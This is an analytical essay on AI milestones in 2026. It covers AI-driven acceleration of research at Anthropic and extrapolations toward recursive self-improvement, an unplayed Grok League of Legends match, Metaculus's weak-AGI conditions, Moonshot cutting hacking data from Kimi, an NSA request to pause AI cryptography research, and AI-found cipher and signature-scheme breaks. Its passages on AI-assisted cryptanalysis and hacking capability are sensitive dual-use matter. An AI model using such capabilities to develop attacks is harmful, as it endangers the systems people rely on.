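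Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates what a doubling would imply for algorithmic progress. If training compute and better algorithms had each contributed one unit of growth a year, and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to double the total from two units to four. With somewhat different weights, Cotra gets a 2- to 3-fold increase in the rate of algorithmic progress.

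Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each, then making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly 12-fold gain, which is consistent with her estimate, although people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

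This makes the slowdown estimates less secure. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that experiments, not human or AI labour, limit progress. They said their model would hold only until AI labour could drive progress by itself. If algorithms now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as Epoch AI's older estimate on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold rise in effective compute would take 1.3 to 1.6 years with flat spending, compared with 1.9 years at the older rates with spending still growing.

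But those figures assume that the new pace would continue through a spending freeze. It might not, because AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments. Under Cotra's square-root rule, a company with only a quarter of the experimental compute it needed would require four times as much labour to keep up its rate of discovery, and running more AI agents would take still more compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that compute limits the pace even in Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.

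Christiano guessed in 2021 that progress would be perhaps twice as fast once AI did most of the research. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic reached that speed while Claude led only about a quarter of the work. The change came in stages that outsiders could partly observe, as Christiano expected, but the stages were short. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. Such an extrapolation has the same weakness as the 2018 compute trend, since it extends a short run of fast growth without showing that the inputs behind it will keep growing. This time, though, one input is the AI itself,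 which improves as the research succeeds.

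## Which AI milestones still wait for someone to attempt them?

AlphaGo was built for Go and AlphaStar for StarCraft II. Because each game needed its own program, a laboratory that chose one game was also choosing to leave others alone. Laboratories' choices still matter, even though the strongest models of 2026 can write software, read images and prove theorems without anyone building a new system for each task. Someone has to give a model the problem, and some tests also need opponents, judges or permission.

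### A League of Legends match without a date

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed on X that Grok 5, the next model from his company xAI, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. OpenAI had passed over the game in 2016 because it lacked a usable interface. Under Musk's conditions, as reported by Sheep Esports, Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, which would avoid that problem. Its vision could be no better than 20/20, and it could react and click no faster than a human.

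Musk said Grok 5 would be able to "play any game just by reading the instructions and experimenting", according to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* (2025). T1, the South Korean team that had just won its third straight world championship, replied that it was ready. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games, which develops League of Legends, wrote "Let's Discuss". IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* (2026) says Musk named T1 in the challenge, but PCGamesN, which quotes the post, says he didn't. T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December 2025 he expected his team to win.

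*Faker, Let's Compete* (Seo, 2025) compared Musk's proposal with AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol and OpenAI Five's win over OG, and noted that earlier programs had relied on methods tuned to one game. A win under Musk's rules would also answer the complaint that OpenAI Five received its information as a list of numbers.

The speed requirement may be the hardest part for a general model. A typical human reaction takes about a quarter of a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce only 25 in that time, barely enough to describe the screen, let alone plan a fight. xAI might therefore need a smaller, faster network trained at length by playing the game. That approach would closely resemble the dedicated projects of 2016 to 2019.

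The match doesn't seem to have taken place. In April 2026 IBTimes Australia found no confirmed date, only rumours that accounts with unusually high win rates on the Korean server belonged to an AI in training. Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of the year, but according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), it still wasn't out on 7 December. xAI could have entered an unreleased version, but there is no sign that it did or that anyone set a date.

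Part of the delay was technical. Musk said his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software that trains and runs xAI's models. In April he said the company was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but did not say which would become Grok 5.

Musk's priorities had also shifted. In August 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a report by The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had fallen behind and he needed their help to catch up. In November he expected Grok 4.8 to fall short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but thought Grok 5 could overtake Opus within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

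A shortage of chips probably isn't the explanation. 凤凰网 cites a SpaceX filing about an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing power from around 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is more than 200 times as many as OpenAI ever used at once to update OpenAI Five's network. Musk could have kept a small fraction of these GPUs for League of Legends if the match had mattered enough to him.

If no AI has played T1 by the end of 2026, forecasters should infer very little about whether one could win, because nobody will have tried.

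AI attempts are easier to arrange in games that don't require a champion to take part. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports a success with agents built on a Google model. Minecraft is a building and survival game that players usually consider beaten when they kill a dragon at the end. The paper says the research had no approval from, or affiliation with, the game's developer, Mojang, or its owner, Microsoft. DeepMind, by contrast, needed Blizzard to build an interface for StarCraft II. The Minecraft paper also cites a separate 2026 project that set out to beat the game with a language model.

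### Four tests and nobody to run them

Questions about general AI can stall in the same way as the League of Legends match. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus when somebody would devise, test and publicly announce such a system, which has to meet four conditions.

| Condition | What the system must do | Model that Mollick credits |
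|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass as a person in a typed conversation, to the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas | Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the exam pages | GPT-4 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Explore all 24 rooms of this Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | None |

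The last column comes from a February 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises the post. Mollick thought three of the four conditions had been met and only the Atari game remained.

That count is generous, because it combines successes from three different models, while the question is about a single system. A more recent model could very probably do everything on Mollick's list, but somebody would have to show it. A Turing test would be particularly hard to arrange. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, hasn't taken place since 2019, so a volunteer would have to recruit judges and human competitors. Companies that train their assistants to admit to being AI also have little reason to enter a contest for passing as a person.

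People have disagreed about which condition is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) named the Turing test, because it is the only one with judges trying to expose the system. By 2026, Mollick thought that condition had been met and that the remaining obstacle was a video game from 1984.

The Atari condition is demanding mainly because of its time limit. Researchers commonly train Atari programs on 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second, which is more than nine times the limit. A general model might need far less practice because its earlier training has already covered what keys, ladders and skulls are.

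*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an attempt with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. The tester concluded that Operator met the condition in the sense the condition's writer had intended, although it struggled with the exact task because of odd weaknesses in its vision. This is a reasonable view of the agent's ability, but it can't settle a question with such specific conditions.

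In August 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was 19 April 2027, and forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would appear by early January 2026. By the end of October the median was six months later, at 17 October 2027, even though models were improving. The Metaculus page doesn't explain the change. Users had listed computing contracts, export controls and a war over Taiwan among the most important factors, but not whether anybody would organise the Turing test.

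That omission can matter a great deal. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that an existing model could meet all four conditions, and thinks there is a 30% chance each year that somebody runs the full set of tests. The chance of a positive result within n years is then

0.9 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

The probability reaches 50% after about 2.3 years, so the forecaster would give that as the median date while believing that the system almost certainly exists already. Someone who read the date as a forecast of technical progress would badly misunderstand it.

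### Skills that developers hold back

Developers can also decide not to make a model good at something. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

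The effect looks larger or smaller depending on the comparison. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. But the model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter for an attack that needs many steps to go right.

Either way, most of the improvement survived. Hacking draws on programming and patient problem-solving, and Moonshot wanted Kimi to be good at both. The maker of a general model therefore gets some hacking ability whether it wants it or not, whereas a laboratory would have no ability at Dota 2 unless it chose to build a program for the game.

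Moonshot's decision also doesn't bind other developers. Sebastian Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the company published the model's weights in early November. Anyone with enough hardware and suitable data could train it further on the missing material.

In cryptography, the pressure to hold back came from a government. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times story from early December that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

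They replied on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

An earlier case shows how little effort such an attack can take. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme proposed as a US standard and meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model worked for 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic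 published the result.

At that price, a company only needs to allow the work to reach a milestone in cryptography, rather than assign a team to it for years. If the two companies did pause, they would deliberately create slack, because attacks would be feasible but the organisations best able to find them wouldn't be looking. The delay would last until another developer had an equally capable model and was willing to use it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

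Secrecy also keeps a capability from being publicly recognized as a milestone. If only a few employees and officials knew about a weakness, outsiders who track progress by published attacks might conclude that the models had stopped improving at cryptography.

### Why did so many theorems arrive at once?

The major mathematical results of 2026 came within a few weeks of each other. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

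On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to the two big open problems in optimization, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. OpenAI's model found an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best value of a quantity under a set of constraints. The algorithm's number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other result disproved the conjecture that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron.

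On 4 December, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the papers construct shapes that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere point for point but never smoothly.

A cluster like this could appear because a single model became good enough to solve many problems at about the same time. It could also appear because OpenAI decided to run its models on a long list of famous problems, some of which an earlier model could have solved. OpenAI also chose when to publish, so hundreds of results can share a release date even if the model found them over several months.

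A hypothetical example shows why counting results can't separate these explanations. Suppose a laboratory gives a model 100 open problems, and the model has a 0.1% chance of solving each. The expected number of solutions is 0.1, so the laboratory will probably have nothing to announce. A year later it gives a better model 1,000 problems, with a 5% chance on each, and expects 50 solutions. The expected number has risen 500-fold, with a factor of 50 coming from the better model and a factor of ten from the decision to try more problems.

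To separate them, someone would have to run the older model on the new list with the same computing budget. Release dates don't show when OpenAI first tried each problem or how often it failed.

Lack of interest can't explain why the most famous problems have gone unsolved. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, and a proof would make anyone's career. A sudden success where so many able people have failed is much better evidence that the solver has improved.

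Mathematicians had also noticed the change before OpenAI's largest release. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The survey measures worry rather than mathematical ability, but almost all the respondents answered before 6 October, so they can't have been reacting to the October results.

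Choosing to attempt a milestone isn't always enough to reach it. According to a November 2026 Yam News report, OpenAI had published partial results on two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award. OpenAI had evidently chosen to work on these two, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, but both remained open.

The choice to make an attempt probably mattered more for a record concerning elliptic curves, a type of equation. A curve's rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches between August and November raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Since the main idea was twenty years old, people might have achieved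 some of the gain earlier by searching harder.

OpenAI's decisions mattered for the four-dimensional result much as developers' decisions did for the game projects. OpenAI used an internal model, so outsiders couldn't have made the same attempt. When only one laboratory has a model that can solve a problem, that laboratory decides when the attempt happens.

### Ciphers that no laboratory chose

Historical ciphers are the clearest case of AI milestones that did not depend on a laboratory choosing to pursue them. Archives hold many encrypted letters that nobody can read, some centuries old. Agence France-Presse (2026) reports in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that people using general-purpose models have solved dozens since mid-September 2026. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi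 Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list in about a month.

OpenAI didn't need a cipher project for this, because the model already had the necessary skills, such as knowing old languages, writing programs to test possible keys, and judging whether the output made sense. Tomokiyo had collected the ciphers to solve. Solutions are also fairly easy to check, because a wrong key usually produces gibberish, while the right one produces a letter that fits its date and recipient.

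The low cost of trying did the rest. Suppose that a model has a billion users and that one in ten million of them tries a particular cipher in a given month. That makes 100 attempts. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The attempts aren't really independent, because everyone is using the same model and may run into the same weakness, which makes the model's ability more important. With so many people trying, a cipher that stays unsolved for long is probably still too hard for the model.

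The situation in games was almost the reverse. Generals.io probably went years without a superhuman program because no large laboratory cared about it and few other people could train one. Even fewer people care about a Napoleonic letter, but one of them was enough, because a user can commit to a goal by typing a request. That can shrink slack from years to days.

The sudden start in September suggests that the newest models had become capable enough to solve these ciphers. Publicity may have contributed, since the first successes would have encouraged other people to try. Earlier models might therefore have been able to solve some of the easier ciphers.

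Ciphers are unusually convenient targets, however. A match against T1 required the team's agreement, but Church needed no opponent's consent, no interface from a game developer and no panel of judges. Many other goals lack these advantages. A new drug, for example, needs a clinical trial no matter how quickly a model can propose the molecule.

The only decision OpenAI still had to make about the ciphers was when to release GPT-6 Astra to the public. If it had waited another six months, Church's letter might have stayed unread for about as long, unless a rival had released a model that could do the same work.
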